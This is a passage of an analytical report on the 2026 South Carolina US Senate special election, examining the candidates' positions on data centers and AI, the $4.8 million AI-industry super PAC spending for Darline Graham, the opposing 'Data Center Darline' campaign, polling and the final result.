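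Writing a day after the debate, Whitener raised questions that the debaters had skipped. She asked who would own each data center, what data it would hold and whether the community would have any say in that. She also asked who would secure any nuclear plants that private companies built, and whether the owners would have to share the power. She supported local control and full transparency, and wrote that she would not back any data center legislation unless it was good for South Carolinians. In the same post she called for an end to government subsidies for industries, which would presumably rule out special tax breaks for data centers.

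### Andrews's moratorium

Andrews campaigned for a two-year moratorium on data center development and a local veto. "If a community says no, the answer is no," she said, according to WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews' victory in South Carolina* (2026). She said the pause would give local officials time and leverage to negotiate with "very wealthy, powerful corporations". Her campaign also argued that data centers would raise electricity and water bills and damage the environment.

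The two promises partly conflict, because a county that wanted a data center could not approve one during the two-year moratorium. It is also unclear how a US senator would deliver either promise. Counties control zoning, and the state legislature had just considered and apparently dropped a moratorium of similar length. Andrews would have to persuade Congress to pass a national pause or press state lawmakers to act.

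Andrews's position was much simpler to campaign on. Public opinion was moving her way even before the general election campaign began. In Pew Research Center surveys that Roll Call cites, the share of American adults who thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% in January to 50% in July and August. Andrews could also say that she wanted what several Republican legislators had proposed that spring, and that Graham's primary opponents had insisted on local consent. Mike Collins, the Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, answered attacks on the subject by saying that he favored local control too. Graham could have said the same, but if she did, reporters didn't include it when they described her position.

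Almost everything Andrews is known to have said about AI concerned data centers. She has no known proposal on safety testing of AI models, on AI and jobs, or on children's use of chatbots, although she was a pediatrician. She also took no known position on federal preemption of state AI laws. Her support for local control does not show where she stands on it, because Congress could override state laws on AI products and still let counties refuse data centers.

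### The October 11 debate

The general election candidates debated only once, for an hour on a Sunday night in Columbia. Garcia (2026) reported in *Senate candidates talk affordability, war and each other in only expected debate* that Whitener took part. It was the state's first all-female debate for a US Senate seat. Data centers were prominent enough to appear in the headline of News From The States' *Social Security, data centers and healthcare* (2026).

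One debate question was directly about AI, and the candidates had to say whether they used it and whether they supported guardrails for it. Graham applauded Trump for creating an AI task force, which put her on the president's side but left open what rules, if any, she wanted. Andrews turned to Graham's fitness for office, saying that Graham had been a good interim choice to replace her brother but had since shown her shortcomings. The discussion "devolved into a squabble over Graham's qualifications", according to *Feud spills onto South Carolina debate stage* (2026), carried by ABC News.

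Much of the hour was similar. On Iran, Andrews brought up Graham's remark that national security was not her thing and asked whether anyone would hand a scalpel to a surgeon who said that about appendectomies. Graham answered that she was at least honest about what she did not know, and accused Andrews of having "flip-flopped on everything". FITSNews headed its report, Powell's *S.C. Succession* (2026), with a line about "seething hostility". The candidates' statements about data centers were still the best evidence of what either would do about AI in the Senate.

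### Graham and Andrews compared

The candidates disagreed most clearly over whether to build data centers and who should have the final say. They were closer on electricity bills than the campaign suggested. Both said they wanted to protect households from higher costs, and Graham was more specific about how.

| Issue | Graham | Andrews |
|---|---|---|
| New data centers | Build them in South Carolina | Two-year moratorium |
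| Local control | No clear position; Fry said she opposed it | Communities can refuse |
| Electricity costs | Tech companies should build the power plants | Warned of higher bills; no detailed cost rule known |
| Water | No known position | Warned of higher bills and environmental damage; no detailed rule known |
| Federal tax breaks | Defended the 2025 law that included them | Attacked them as a giveaway |
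| Competition with China | A reason to build | No known position |
| AI guardrails | Applauded Trump's AI task force | No known proposal |
| Federal preemption | No known position, but backed Trump's whole agenda | No known position |
| Child safety and jobs | No known position on AI's effects | No known position on AI's effects |

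## The $4.8 million spent for Graham

American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent $374,286 supporting Lindsey Graham in 2026 before he died, according to Citation Needed. It began advertising for his sister after the first round of the special primary, and Building the Future joined it in October. Two days after the election, Stan put the two committees' spending for her at $4.8 million. The network spent more only on its campaign against Bores in New York. Its second-largest amount in support of a candidate was $1.4 million, for Jesse L. Jackson, a Democrat running for the House in Illinois.

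### When the money came

Super PACs must report large independent expenditures to the FEC within 48 hours, and within 24 hours in the last 20 days before an election. Trackers add up these reports as they come in, so their totals on different dates show roughly when a committee spent its money. The ad-tracking company AdImpact also covered the start of the race in its *South Carolina Senate Special Primary Ad Analysis*, published on August 10, the day before the first round. The analysis lists the groups then advertising for Darline Graham, and American Mission is not among them.

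| Date | Committee | Spent for Graham so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 10 | American Mission | No ads | AdImpact |
| Late September | American Mission | Just over $1.1 million | *Data Center Darline* |
| September 30 | Building the Future | Nothing | Transformer |
| Early October | American Mission | $1,194,965 | Citation Needed |
| October 30 | Both | $4.5 million | Rouhandeh |
| November 5 | Both | $4.8 million | Stan |
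| December 1 | Building the Future | $2.51 million | Transformer |
| Early December | Both | $5.2 million | Citation Needed |

At least $3.6 million of the $4.8 million, or three quarters, was spent in the last four weeks of the campaign, since American Mission had spent about $1.2 million by early October. Building the Future spent about $2.5 million of that $3.6 million, all of it on the general election, as its ads started in mid-October. American Mission spent on both the runoff and the general election.

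Citation Needed's total is about $400,000 higher than Stan's, for reasons that are unclear. Late reports could explain the gap, or the tracker may have included the $374,286 that American Mission spent for Lindsey Graham. American Mission spent between $2.3 million and $2.7 million for Darline Graham, depending on which total is right, roughly as much as Building the Future did.

### Conflicting figures in the press

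Several reports from the last month of the campaign seem to contradict each other. Rouhandeh attributed the $4.5 million to "recent Q3" filings with the FEC, but when the third quarter ended on September 30, Building the Future had spent nothing and American Mission had spent just over $1.1 million. The figure matches the total spent by the day the article appeared, so Rouhandeh probably used a running total that also included the 24- and 48-hour reports from October.

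NBC News reported on October 6 that outside Republican groups had spent $687,000 on ads in the race since early September, not counting the runoff. The same day, CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million into Darline Graham's South Carolina Senate* (2026) reported a much larger commitment. By October 19, outside groups had spent about $6.6 million on Graham's side since early September, according to *Darline Graham Gets $6.6 MILLION From Outside Groups in Campaign Bailout* (Erfan, 2026). Erfan's newsletter opposed Graham, but the figure comes from the Post and Courier, a Charleston newspaper. Of the $6.6 million, about $4.5 million paid for attacks on Andrews and $2.1 million for ads promoting Graham.

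The other apparent conflict is between Stan and Sledge. Stan called the $4.8 million the AI industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election race, while Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge's analysis, published on October 29, used FEC records and independent ratings of each race.

Both claims can be true, because 5% of such a large total is still a few million dollars. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. Five percent of those two sums together is $2.9 million. Five percent of the $79 million that AI super PACs had spent by the end of the election is about $4 million, close to the amount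 spent for Graham in the general election by then. If South Carolina was contested in Sledge's ratings, that money would have made up most or all of the 5%. If the state was still rated safe, the network had even less money in close races than its spending for Graham suggests.

Stan's description is accurate for Leading the Future. The network spent about $10 million on general election races, mostly for safe seats, and about 40% of that supported Graham. The description is less certain for AI super PACs as a whole. Rouhandeh found that groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans, and that their main target was Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. The spending against him could have been about as large as the spending for Graham.

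### The money for the nomination

Citation Needed's early October figure combines American Mission's runoff and general election spending. Other figures allow an estimate of the runoff share.

States Newsroom's *Here’s what happened to the late Sen. Graham’s leftover campaign dollars* (2026) found that outside groups spent at least $5 million supporting Graham during the special primary and runoff. Two super PACs that had worked for her brother, Security Is Strength and Palmetto Action, spent $3.4 million of this, and MAGA Inc. spent nearly $830,000. That leaves a little under $800,000 for American Mission and all other groups.

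If NBC's figure is right and outside Republican groups together spent only $687,000 on ads between early September and October 6, American Mission cannot have spent more than that on ads in those weeks. It had spent about $1.2 million by October 6, so it probably spent at least $500,000 earlier, during the runoff.

American Mission therefore probably spent between $500,000 and $800,000 to help Graham win the nomination. The true figure could be higher, because the States Newsroom totals are minimums, or lower, if American Mission spent much of its September money on things other than ads. It cannot have been more than about $1.2 million.

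Even the higher estimate is a small part of what Graham's supporters spent. Outside groups spent $5 million supporting her and at least $4.9 million opposing Norman, with nearly all of the opposition money coming from Security Is Strength and Palmetto Action. American Mission spent between 5% and 8% of the combined $9.9 million. Outside groups on Norman's side spent about $900,000. Norman had good reason to complain about outside money on the night he lost, but AI investors had supplied little of it.

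Invest in Tomorrow, a group funded by clean energy companies, had a clearer grievance against Norman. It announced it was spending $1 million to defeat him because he had fought tax credits for clean energy. Its chairman's statement did not mention Graham.

### The ads

It is unclear what American Mission's and Building the Future's ads for Graham said, or whether any of them mentioned AI. American Mission's FEC reports give little detail about its ads. For example, its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) on spending for Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, lists one payment of $276,802.78 to Summit Ridge Media Group for "media placement", which could mean television, radio or the internet.

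Other super PACs in the race reported their spending in more detail. Security Is Strength PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed three days before the runoff, lists $45,000 for telephone advertising bought from one named company and $92,427.39 for television advertising bought from another.

The Campaign Legal Center's complaint to the FEC concerns how American Mission reported its spending. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* says American Mission reported paying a single company for a wide array of goods and services. If the complaint is right, the FEC reports do not show who made the ads or how much of the money paid for airtime.

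AdImpact counted $305,000 of American Mission ads for Lindsey Graham before the June primary, about four fifths of what the committee reported spending in support of him, so most of the money for his sister probably went to ads too.

The ads probably promoted Graham and left the attacks on Andrews to other groups, since nearly all the network's spending against candidates targeted Bores.

Koltai's study of online video ads, published the day before the election, is the best guide to what the network's ads usually said. It found that ads from both Leading the Future's and Public First's super PACs often did not mention AI, and none of the four ads that open the study does. Both groups' ads could sound friendly or hostile to Trump, depending on the audience. In Texas, Public First's Republican arm advertised for Carlos De La Cruz and its Democratic arm for Colin Allred.

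An American Mission ad for Graham would probably have followed the same pattern and been about Trump. AdImpact found that 59% of broadcast ad airings before the first round of the special primary were about him, and that Graham's own ads stressed his endorsement. Other leading subjects were immigration, government debt and inflation. AdImpact did not list AI among the main themes.

The content of Building the Future's ads is harder to guess. The committee's purpose gave it more reason to mention data centers, but they were so unpopular that an ad reminding voters of Graham's position might have lost her votes. Koltai's study cannot settle the question because the ads it links to come from a search of Google's political ad archive that ended on October 23, about a week after Building the Future began advertising.

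At least one ad on Graham's side used AI-generated content. The ad, from Security Is Strength, called Fry a career politician "rejected by President Trump".

### The candidates' own money

Graham's campaign had raised $1,917,646 by October 14, according to the FEC's *GRAHAM, DARLINE*, a summary of her campaign's finances. Individual donors gave $724,282 of this, including less than $78,000 in donations too small to require itemizing. Political committees gave $499,500, and other committees authorized to raise money for her transferred $672,864. The two AI super PACs spent 2.5 times as much as her campaign had raised.

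The campaign had about $630,000 left for the last three weeks. In roughly the same period, Building the Future alone spent four times that amount.

Andrews had raised $24.2 million by the same date, nearly 13 times as much as Graham. She had raised $10.8 million by the end of June, when she still expected to face Lindsey Graham, and had spent all but $4.1 million of it. She then raised more than $13 million in three and a half months. The AI industry's $4.8 million for Darline Graham equaled about a fifth of Andrews's total.

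These figures probably understate the difference in buying power. Television stations must offer candidates their lowest rates in the 60 days before a general election, but super PACs have no such right and often pay much more for the same slot. Andrews could also choose the content of her own ads and change them when she wanted, while Graham had no say over the super PACs' ads.

Graham did have one source of money she could coordinate with, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which Tim Scott chaired and which ran the party's Senate campaign efforts. On July 24, her brother's campaign transferred $500,000 to the committee. Federal law let one candidate's campaign give another only $2,000 per election, so his campaign could give hers just $4,000 directly for the primary and runoff. But a recent Supreme Court decision had allowed party committees to spend without limit in coordination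 with their candidates. By August 10, her campaign and the committee had spent $442,000 on coordinated ads. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, told States Newsroom that the race was the "first major test" of the decision.

Graham also inherited much of her brother's campaign staff and took over his leadership PAC, a committee that politicians use mainly to support colleagues. For a first-time candidate with three weeks to campaign, the staff and the PAC were probably worth more than American Mission's money in August.

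### Other outside groups

Security Is Strength was the most important outside group on Graham's side for most of the campaign. It had reserved $8.4 million of fall advertising at the end of June, before Lindsey Graham died. It is unclear how much of this it used, since groups can cancel reservations and it raised only about $4.5 million in the third quarter. It still supplied most of the $6.6 million that outside groups spent on her side between early September and October 19.

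| Campaign or group | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Andrews's campaign | $24.2 million | Raised by October 14 |
| Security Is Strength | $8.4 million | Ads reserved for the fall |
| Security Is Strength and Palmetto Action | $8.2 million | Spent on the primary and runoff, for Graham or against Norman |
| Republican super PAC in the CBS News report | $5 million | Committed to the general election |
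| American Mission and Building the Future | $4.8 million | Spent on the runoff and general election |
| Graham's campaign | $1.9 million | Raised by October 14 |
| MAGA Inc. | $0.8 million | Spent the day before the runoff |

MAGA Inc.'s $827,711 was its largest independent expenditure of the year up to that point, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump super PAC pours $828,000 into South Carolina to boost Graham Nordone* (2026). It was still small relative to the group's funds, which ABC News' *MAGA Inc. spends $827,000 to back Darline Graham on final day* (2026) puts at more than $400 million at the end of July. Senate Republican leaders had been urging Trump's team to pay more of the cost of electing the candidates he endorsed. The AI super PACs spent almost six times as much for Graham as MAGA Inc. spent on the runoff.

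Fellowship PAC, a cryptocurrency group, also supported both Grahams. Citation Needed later reported that Fellowship and American Mission had together spent $2,291,378 to support Darline Graham. American Mission had already spent about $1.2 million, so Fellowship had spent no more than $1.1 million by then.

Andrews had outside help too. Wu (2026), in *Democratic group launches campaign to boost Graham challenger*, reported on September 17 that a Democratic group, encouraged by recent polls, was starting a campaign for her. But the Post and Courier's analysis showed that Graham's side outspent hers by roughly $3 million in the weeks before October 19. Outside groups more than made up for Graham's weak fundraising in that period, although Andrews had been able to spend heavily for months before it.

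Leading the Future could have spent several times as much on Graham. The network had $34 million on hand in October and still had just over $20 million after the election.

### Why the network backed her

Neither committee is known to have explained why it chose Graham in particular, and their stated reasons were general. On July 17, the day Trump asked her to run, Leading the Future's spokesperson Jesse Hunt told Axios that the network's money would help it continue "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Building the Future's stated purpose was to support candidates who shared its agenda on data centers, and Graham's remark on August 3 qualified her for its help. But she had said too little about AI itself to be an obvious champion.

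Other explanations for the spending are inferences. Rouhandeh argued that its size reflected the industry's desperation to keep its allies as the public turned against it, and did not mean that Graham was an outstanding advocate for AI. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026), described the industry as trying to "assert its power", with Graham's election as its first goal. The two accounts agree that the industry faced political difficulties but differ on whether it was defending itself or showing strength.

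The network's support for her brother suggests that it did not choose candidates only by their record on AI. American Mission backed Lindsey Graham in 2026 even though he had voted in 2025 to remove the ban on state AI laws. It may have valued a senior senator who was close to Trump, or wanted to be on good terms with the likely winner. His sister was a newcomer, but she had Trump's endorsement and said she supported his whole agenda, which included federal preemption of state AI laws.

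Graham's chances of winning were probably a factor in August. The Republican nominee was expected to hold the seat, so helping her in the runoff looked like an inexpensive way to gain an ally in the Senate for six years. That fits the network's preference for safe seats. The race became close only later, when Andrews caught up in the polls.

By October the network could either leave the race to other Republican groups, as it did in most close contests, or spend much more to protect a candidate it had already supported. Two plausible reasons for the late surge in spending are that Andrews wanted a two-year moratorium on data centers and that a Democratic victory would make it harder for Republicans to keep control of the Senate. Nobody at the network is known to have given either reason.

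Graham's August remark alone is unlikely to explain the spending, given its timing. If the remark had been the main reason, American Mission could have spent heavily during the runoff, when its money might have decided the nomination. Building the Future had not launched by then, but once it had, it waited to advertise until mid-October, when Graham was already in trouble.

Citation Needed lists $34,116 in direct contributions to Graham's campaign from Andreessen Horowitz, Microsoft, Palantir and one other company, or from their executives. Microsoft and Palantir, or their executives, had also given to her brother.

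## How the AI backing became a campaign issue

Graham's Republican rivals were the first to attack her over data centers. On August 4, Fry accused her of wanting "unfettered data centers". On August 7, Portuondo (2026) reported in *Energy politics prominent in big South Carolina Senate primary* that upstarts in the race were using AI infrastructure and solar manufacturing to undercut their rivals.

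When Fry attacked Graham's position, American Mission had not yet begun advertising for her, so there was no AI money behind her to criticize. Norman had a better opportunity to make an issue of the AI backing in the runoff, when the committee was spending to help her beat him. He complained about outside money but is not known to have singled out the AI donors, who had supplied little of it.

### The nickname and the website

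It is unclear who first called her "Data Center Darline". The earliest datable use is on *Data Center Darline*, a website that Andrews's campaign paid for and built in September. The page links to a television report from September 18, and the campaign last edited the page on September 28, so the finished version dates from between those days. A simpler version may have gone up earlier.

Andrews's timing was good. Six South Carolina counties imposed moratoriums on data centers in September alone, according to *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail* (OToole, 2026). That brought the total since January to 13 of the state's 46 counties, and at least two more were considering one. Because the state is so Republican, many of the officials who voted for the moratoriums probably belonged to Graham's party.

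The website opens with the promise of "tax breaks for Big Tech" and "higher costs for South Carolina", followed by video of Graham's debate remarks. The misdated claim about her support for federal tax breaks and a section headed "Follow the money" appear below the video. In that section, the campaign wrote that a pro-AI super PAC had spent over $1.1 million to buy the seat and "install their puppet", and named Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as donors. Another section, called "The receipts", links to C-SPAN's recording of the debate and the FEC's records of the spending, so visitors can check some of this themselves.

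The claim about the money is accurate. American Mission had spent just over $1.1 million by then. The donors had given to Leading the Future, which passed money on to American Mission. The campaign left out that step but did not mislead anyone about where the money came from.

The local part of the website is weaker. The campaign presented the projects in Spartanburg and Colleton County as "Darline's data centers", and one Spartanburg resident called the project there "the biggest nightmare of our lives". Nothing on the page connects Graham to either project. State regulators and county officials were deciding on the projects, and a US senator had no vote.

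The AI money more than quadrupled between the campaign's last edit to the site and the election, so the network spent most of it when her opponent was already using the spending against her. The network may have thought the damage was already done, or that the seat was worth the extra criticism.

Andrews often repeated the nickname on the campaign trail, according to Rouhandeh, but nobody seems to have counted how often she used it in speeches or ads. She used it to accuse Graham of working for technology companies instead of the voters, which fit the rest of her message. ABC News' *South Carolina Senate race gets unexpectedly close* (2026) describes Andrews telling voters that Graham would join a Washington cabal that enriched itself and cared little about people at home. At the October debate, she called Graham "the White House's ambassador to South Carolina", suggesting that Graham would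 work for Trump.

### The claim that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign"

By the end of October, an outside group, Government That Works PAC, was using the nickname too. Its ad, which Rouhandeh quotes, shows portraits of former South Carolina leaders while a narrator asks whether Graham is ready to join them. The narrator says that Washington insiders "handpicked her" and that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". The ad ends with the nickname and a warning that she will put data centers' needs ahead of the viewer's.

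Andrews also told Newsweek that insiders had "handpicked" Graham. An outside group may legally reuse a candidate's public statements, so the shared wording does not show that the two coordinated. Rouhandeh calls Government That Works a dark money group, meaning that the public cannot see who ultimately funds it. American Mission's main donors, by contrast, are named in FEC filings.

The ad's claim is easier to test if three kinds of money are kept separate: what AI investors and executives gave to super PACs, what companies that operate data centers gave, and what reached Graham's own campaign.

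| Money | Amount | Known source | Did Graham's campaign receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Mission's spending | $2.3 million to $2.7 million | Mostly Leading the Future, whose main donors were Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | No |
| Building the Future's spending | About $2.5 million | No donor named in its early filings | No |
| Contributions from four companies or their executives | $34,116 | Andreessen Horowitz, Microsoft, Palantir and one other company | Yes |

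Graham's campaign received none of the super PACs' money, and she had no legal say in how they spent it. The $34,116 was less than 2% of what her campaign had raised by mid-October. News reports sometimes failed to distinguish the super PACs' spending from donations to her campaign. Rouhandeh, for example, wrote that Graham had "received" $4.5 million from AI groups, although the groups spent that money themselves.

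There is also little evidence that data center operators paid for any of it. Microsoft runs many data centers, but its share of the direct contributions was at most $34,116, and some or all of that may have come from executives. American Mission's known money came from investors and the president of an AI company. These donors have a strong interest in data centers, but they are a different group from the operators.

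Building the Future is harder to judge because its money may have come from Build American AI, a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Moore describes the nonprofit as backed by Andreessen and Brockman, which suggests the same investors and executives funded it, but it could also have taken money from data center operators. The ad's makers had no public record showing that it did.

The claim is closer to the truth if "her campaign" means everyone's efforts to elect Graham. By October 30, the two AI super PACs had spent more than twice as much for her as her own campaign had raised by mid-October, but most of the outside money on her side came from other groups.

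The records do not fully support the claim about regulation. Leading the Future's main demand was federal preemption of laws on AI products, which would not necessarily stop a county from refusing a data center. Build American AI had praised Texas for asking companies to pay for the infrastructure their data centers needed. Graham had said that technology companies should build their own power plants, which would be a costly requirement.

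There is no known evidence that Graham promised anyone lighter regulation in return for support. She made her "build data centers" remark before American Mission spent anything for her, so its ads cannot have prompted that opinion. The donors may have liked the remark, or they may have cared more about her support for Trump's agenda.

The ad named the wrong industry and invented a demand for no regulation at all. A more accurate ad would have said that AI investors and executives who wanted light regulation were spending more to elect Graham than she had raised herself. That would still have been damaging among voters who disliked data centers.

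The line about insiders is partly fair, given what Trump and McMaster did for her, but Republican voters had since nominated her over nine other candidates.

### Graham's response

Graham is not known to have responded to the nickname, the website or the ad. Her team did not reply when Newsweek asked for comment in the last week of the campaign. After the election, WSOC TV described her position on data centers much as she had in August, as a matter of keeping America competitive in technology.

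Graham could have answered that she did not control the super PACs, that the tax breaks mentioned on Andrews's website became law a year before she joined the Senate, and that she wanted technology companies to supply their own power so that households would not pay for it. She could also have pointed out that Andrews was benefiting from an ad by a group that did not disclose its donors.

Her silence may have been deliberate. Any of these replies would have required her to talk about AI money and data centers, and an explanation of campaign finance law is much harder to remember than a three-word nickname. The drawback was that few voters were likely to learn about her power plant proposal from anyone else. By mid-October, her campaign couldn't afford many ads about the subject anyway.

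Her allies did little to explain the AI industry's support. Leading the Future is not known to have defended its spending for her. Build American AI ran a campaign defending data centers in general, which Axios described as supporters "punching back", but it started in other states, and South Carolinians may never have seen it. The closest thing to a defense of the money was a description of all the outside spending on Graham's side as an "insurance policy" for a Republican victory, which ABC News reported after the October debate. That explained why Republicans wanted the money but not why AI investors supported Graham.

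### How much attention the issue received

National reporters had noticed the backlash against data centers before Andrews's website existed. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* (2026), broadcast the day after Graham won the runoff, reported that opposition to data centers seemed to unite voters who disagreed about much else, and that the subject could be a defining issue in some races.

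Data centers also came up in South Carolina's race for governor. *What SC's GOP and Dem gov candidates said about data centers* (Garcia, 2026) covered a debate between the Republican attorney general, Alan Wilson, and the Democratic state representative Jermaine Johnson, held four weeks before the election. The headline mentioned data centers and taxes. Voters were hearing about data centers from candidates who had nothing to do with Graham's backers, so it is hard to tell how much of the attention to data centers was due to the AI money.

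Reporters differed on how important the issue was at the Senate debate five days later. News From The States put it in a headline with Social Security and healthcare, while the headline on Garcia's report mentioned affordability, war and the candidates' attacks on each other. On the eve of the election, ABC News wrote mostly about Graham's inexperience, Trump's role, the economy and the war with Iran, and mentioned AI as one of the subjects of the debate.

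There is no known count of how many general election ads in South Carolina mentioned data centers or AI, or how much they cost. AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* found rapid growth in data center ads nationwide over a few months. AdImpact's earlier analysis of ads in the state covered only the Republican primary and ended weeks before Andrews's website appeared.

On election day, WSOC-TV's *Graham, Andrews face off in historic SC election* (2026) reported that affordability was among both candidates' top priorities. Graham talked about a balanced budget amendment, manufacturing jobs, lower taxes and the $40 trillion national debt. Andrews, the candidate with the most to gain from talking about data centers, put them third when she told Newsweek that voters wanted a senator who would lower their costs, end the war, stand up to data centers and special interests, and fix the healthcare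 system.

Data centers were probably a secondary issue, behind the cost of living and Graham's fitness for office, but they overlapped with both. Andrews presented data centers as a cause of higher electricity and water bills, and the nickname reminded people of the complaint that others had chosen Graham for the job.

Some voters cared a great deal about the issue. Preston Stegall, who voted in Rock Hill, told WSOC TV that he was "avidly opposed to AI and data centers". He works in a creative profession and worried about what AI could do to his work. Andrews had no known policy on AI and jobs, but her campaign against data centers could still appeal to people whose main worry about AI was something other than data centers.

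### The national polls

Opinion polls helped explain why Andrews chose the subject, but they measured different things:

- Gallup asked about data centers near people's homes, and seven in ten Americans opposed building them in their area.
- CNN asked about AI more broadly. In its September poll, which it published on the 24th, more than 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI.
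- Pew asked about household energy costs, and by the summer half of adults thought data centers were mostly bad for them.

Gallup's result supports Andrews's local veto more directly than her two-year moratorium. Someone who does not want a data center nearby may be happy for another county to have one, which was roughly Fry's position in August. CNN's result is even less relevant to the South Carolina dispute, since a person can worry about AI without having an opinion on where to put data centers.

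These were also national polls, and they did not measure how many people would change their vote over the issue. They do show that Andrews took little risk in opposing data centers, since she could expect most people to agree with her. Graham had to persuade people that something they did not want nearby was good for the country.

### The industry's critics

Public First is not known to have spent anything in the South Carolina race. By October 30, Rouhandeh had counted about $21 million in spending on candidates nationwide by groups skeptical of AI, with $11 million in support and nearly $10 million in opposition. The count must leave out some spending, since Public First had spent more than $11 million on Bores alone. It may cover only candidates who were still running. In that count, only Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman, and Carlos De La Cruz, the Texas Republican, had received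 more than $1 million in support. If the count is complete for South Carolina, Andrews received no more than $1 million from these groups, and possibly nothing. The groups could also have spent against Graham, but their largest target was Husted in Ohio.

Public First had several possible reasons to stay out. Andrews had far more money than Graham and did not obviously need help. Andrews was campaigning against data centers but had no known proposal on AI safeguards, Public First's main concern. Public First was also trying to win over conservatives, and attacking a Republican whom Trump had personally asked to run would not have helped.

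In the New York primary, Public First had answered Leading the Future's attacks by spending heavily for Bores. In South Carolina, by contrast, Andrews's campaign and a group that supported Democratic Senate candidates made the AI money an issue, and Andrews could pay for her part of the attack with her donors' money.

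## The result and how far AI explains it

Andrews beat Graham by 91,810 votes out of just over two million. She was the first Democrat to win a statewide race in South Carolina since 2006 and the first woman the state had elected to the Senate. In the last days of the campaign, ten of thirteen prominent forecasters gave Graham a slight edge, and the other three called the race a toss-up.

### The polls

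The final polling averages had Graham at 46.9% and Andrews at 45.7%. Graham got 46.6%, almost exactly her average, but Andrews finished more than five points above hers. Most voters who told pollsters they were undecided seem to have voted for Andrews. Pollsters may also have misjudged who would turn out. In an October poll by the Citadel, a military college in Charleston, Graham led by four points among likely voters, while Andrews led by five among all registered voters.

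Four firms polled the race more than once, so their results give some idea of how it changed.

| Pollster | First result | Last result |
|---|---|---|
| Impact Research (Democratic) | Between a tie and Andrews by 3, August | Andrews by 1, mid-October |
| InsiderAdvantage (Republican) | Graham by 2, early September | Graham by 1, late September |
| Rasmussen Reports (Republican) | Graham by 5, mid-September | Graham by 3, late October |
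| Trafalgar Group (Republican) | Graham by 1, late September | Graham by 2, November 1 |

None of these changes is larger than the polls' margins of error. Andrews's campaign launched its "Data Center Darline" website in September, and the AI super PACs did most of their spending from early October onwards. If the slogan or the ads had moved many voters, the later polls should have shown it. The polls could have missed a smaller effect, since the averages were off by nearly six points on the final margin.

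Andrews was also competitive before Darline Graham entered politics. In June, a poll by the Democratic firm Impact Research put her three points behind Lindsey Graham. Public Policy Polling, another Democratic firm, tested her in mid-July against eight well-known Republicans, though not against Darline Graham. Andrews got 41% or 42% in every matchup, and the Republicans got between 36% and 44%. Norman led her by one point. The seat already looked less safe than its history suggested, though many voters were undecided in July and the Democratic firms may have overstated Andrews's support.

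### Graham and Alan Wilson

Alan Wilson, the state's Republican attorney general, beat Jermaine Johnson for governor that night by almost exactly the margin by which Graham lost.

| | US Senate | Governor |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | Graham, 952,191 (46.64%) | Wilson, 1,051,334 (51.58%) |
| Democrat | Andrews, 1,044,001 (51.14%) | Johnson, 960,534 (47.13%) |
| Others | 45,295 (2.22%) | About 26,000 (1.29%) |
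| Margin | Andrews by 91,810 | Wilson by 90,800 |

The two Republicans faced the same electorate on the same day, so comparing their results removes much of the effect of factors they shared, including the economy, the war with Iran and Trump's standing. Graham got 99,143 fewer votes than Wilson, and Andrews got 83,467 more than Johnson. Minor and write-in candidates got about 19,000 more votes in the Senate race than in the governor's race. Most of the Wilson voters who did not vote for Graham therefore seem to have voted for Andrews.

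About 46,000 voters switching from one candidate to the other, roughly one in every 44 people who voted, would have reversed the Senate result, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. The two Republicans' margins differ by 182,610 votes, equivalent to about 91,000 switches. If AI hurt Graham and had no effect on Wilson, it would have had to cause about half of that difference to cost her the seat. If AI only made Republicans skip the Senate race or choose a minor candidate, it would have had to affect about 92,000 people, because each lost vote changes the margin by only one.

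AI could also have hurt both Republicans. Data centers came up in the governor's race too, and the gap between Wilson and Graham would not show votes that both lost over them. The calculation therefore reflects the effect of the nickname and the AI money better than the overall effect of data centers.

Graham lost because the year was bad for Republicans and because she did much worse than Wilson, the Republican candidate for governor on the same ballot. Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, but Wilson won by only 4.5, in one of the state's closest races for governor in decades. Graham's margin was nine points worse than Wilson's. In a year like 2024, she could have run nine points behind the rest of her party and still won comfortably.

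The national mood alone would explain Republican defeats elsewhere better than Graham's. Democrats won eight Senate seats from Republicans in states Trump had carried in 2024, and in Texas and Ohio they also won the governorship. South Carolina voters elected a Republican governor but rejected Graham, so something about her or her campaign must have mattered.

### Her experience

The best evidence concerns her qualifications. A New York Times/Siena poll of 707 likely voters, taken from October 19 to 26, had the race tied at 48%. In it, 51% of all voters and 18% of Republicans thought Graham lacked the experience to do the job well, while 54% of all voters and 22% of Republicans thought Andrews had the experience she needed. Andrews had never held office either, so voters were not simply objecting to a newcomer. In August, Graham had given them a particular reason to doubt her when she said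 national security was "not my thing."

These doubts were common enough to have decided the election. If Republicans were about half of the electorate, 18% of them would be around 180,000 people. Graham would have lost the seat if a quarter of that group had switched from her to Andrews. The poll did not establish how many did. Some people who doubted her experience surely voted for her anyway, and others may have already decided against her for other reasons and mentioned her experience when a pollster asked.

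### Trump and the primary

Mark Sanford, the former governor who ran against Graham in August, blamed Trump. He called the result "a Waterloo moment" for the president and said voters felt Trump had "forced" Graham on them, according to Raw Story's *Dem's stealth campaign pays off to deliver 'Waterloo moment for Trump'* (2026), which draws on Semafor's reporting. Sanford is not a neutral judge, because he had lost to Graham and had been at odds with Trump for years.

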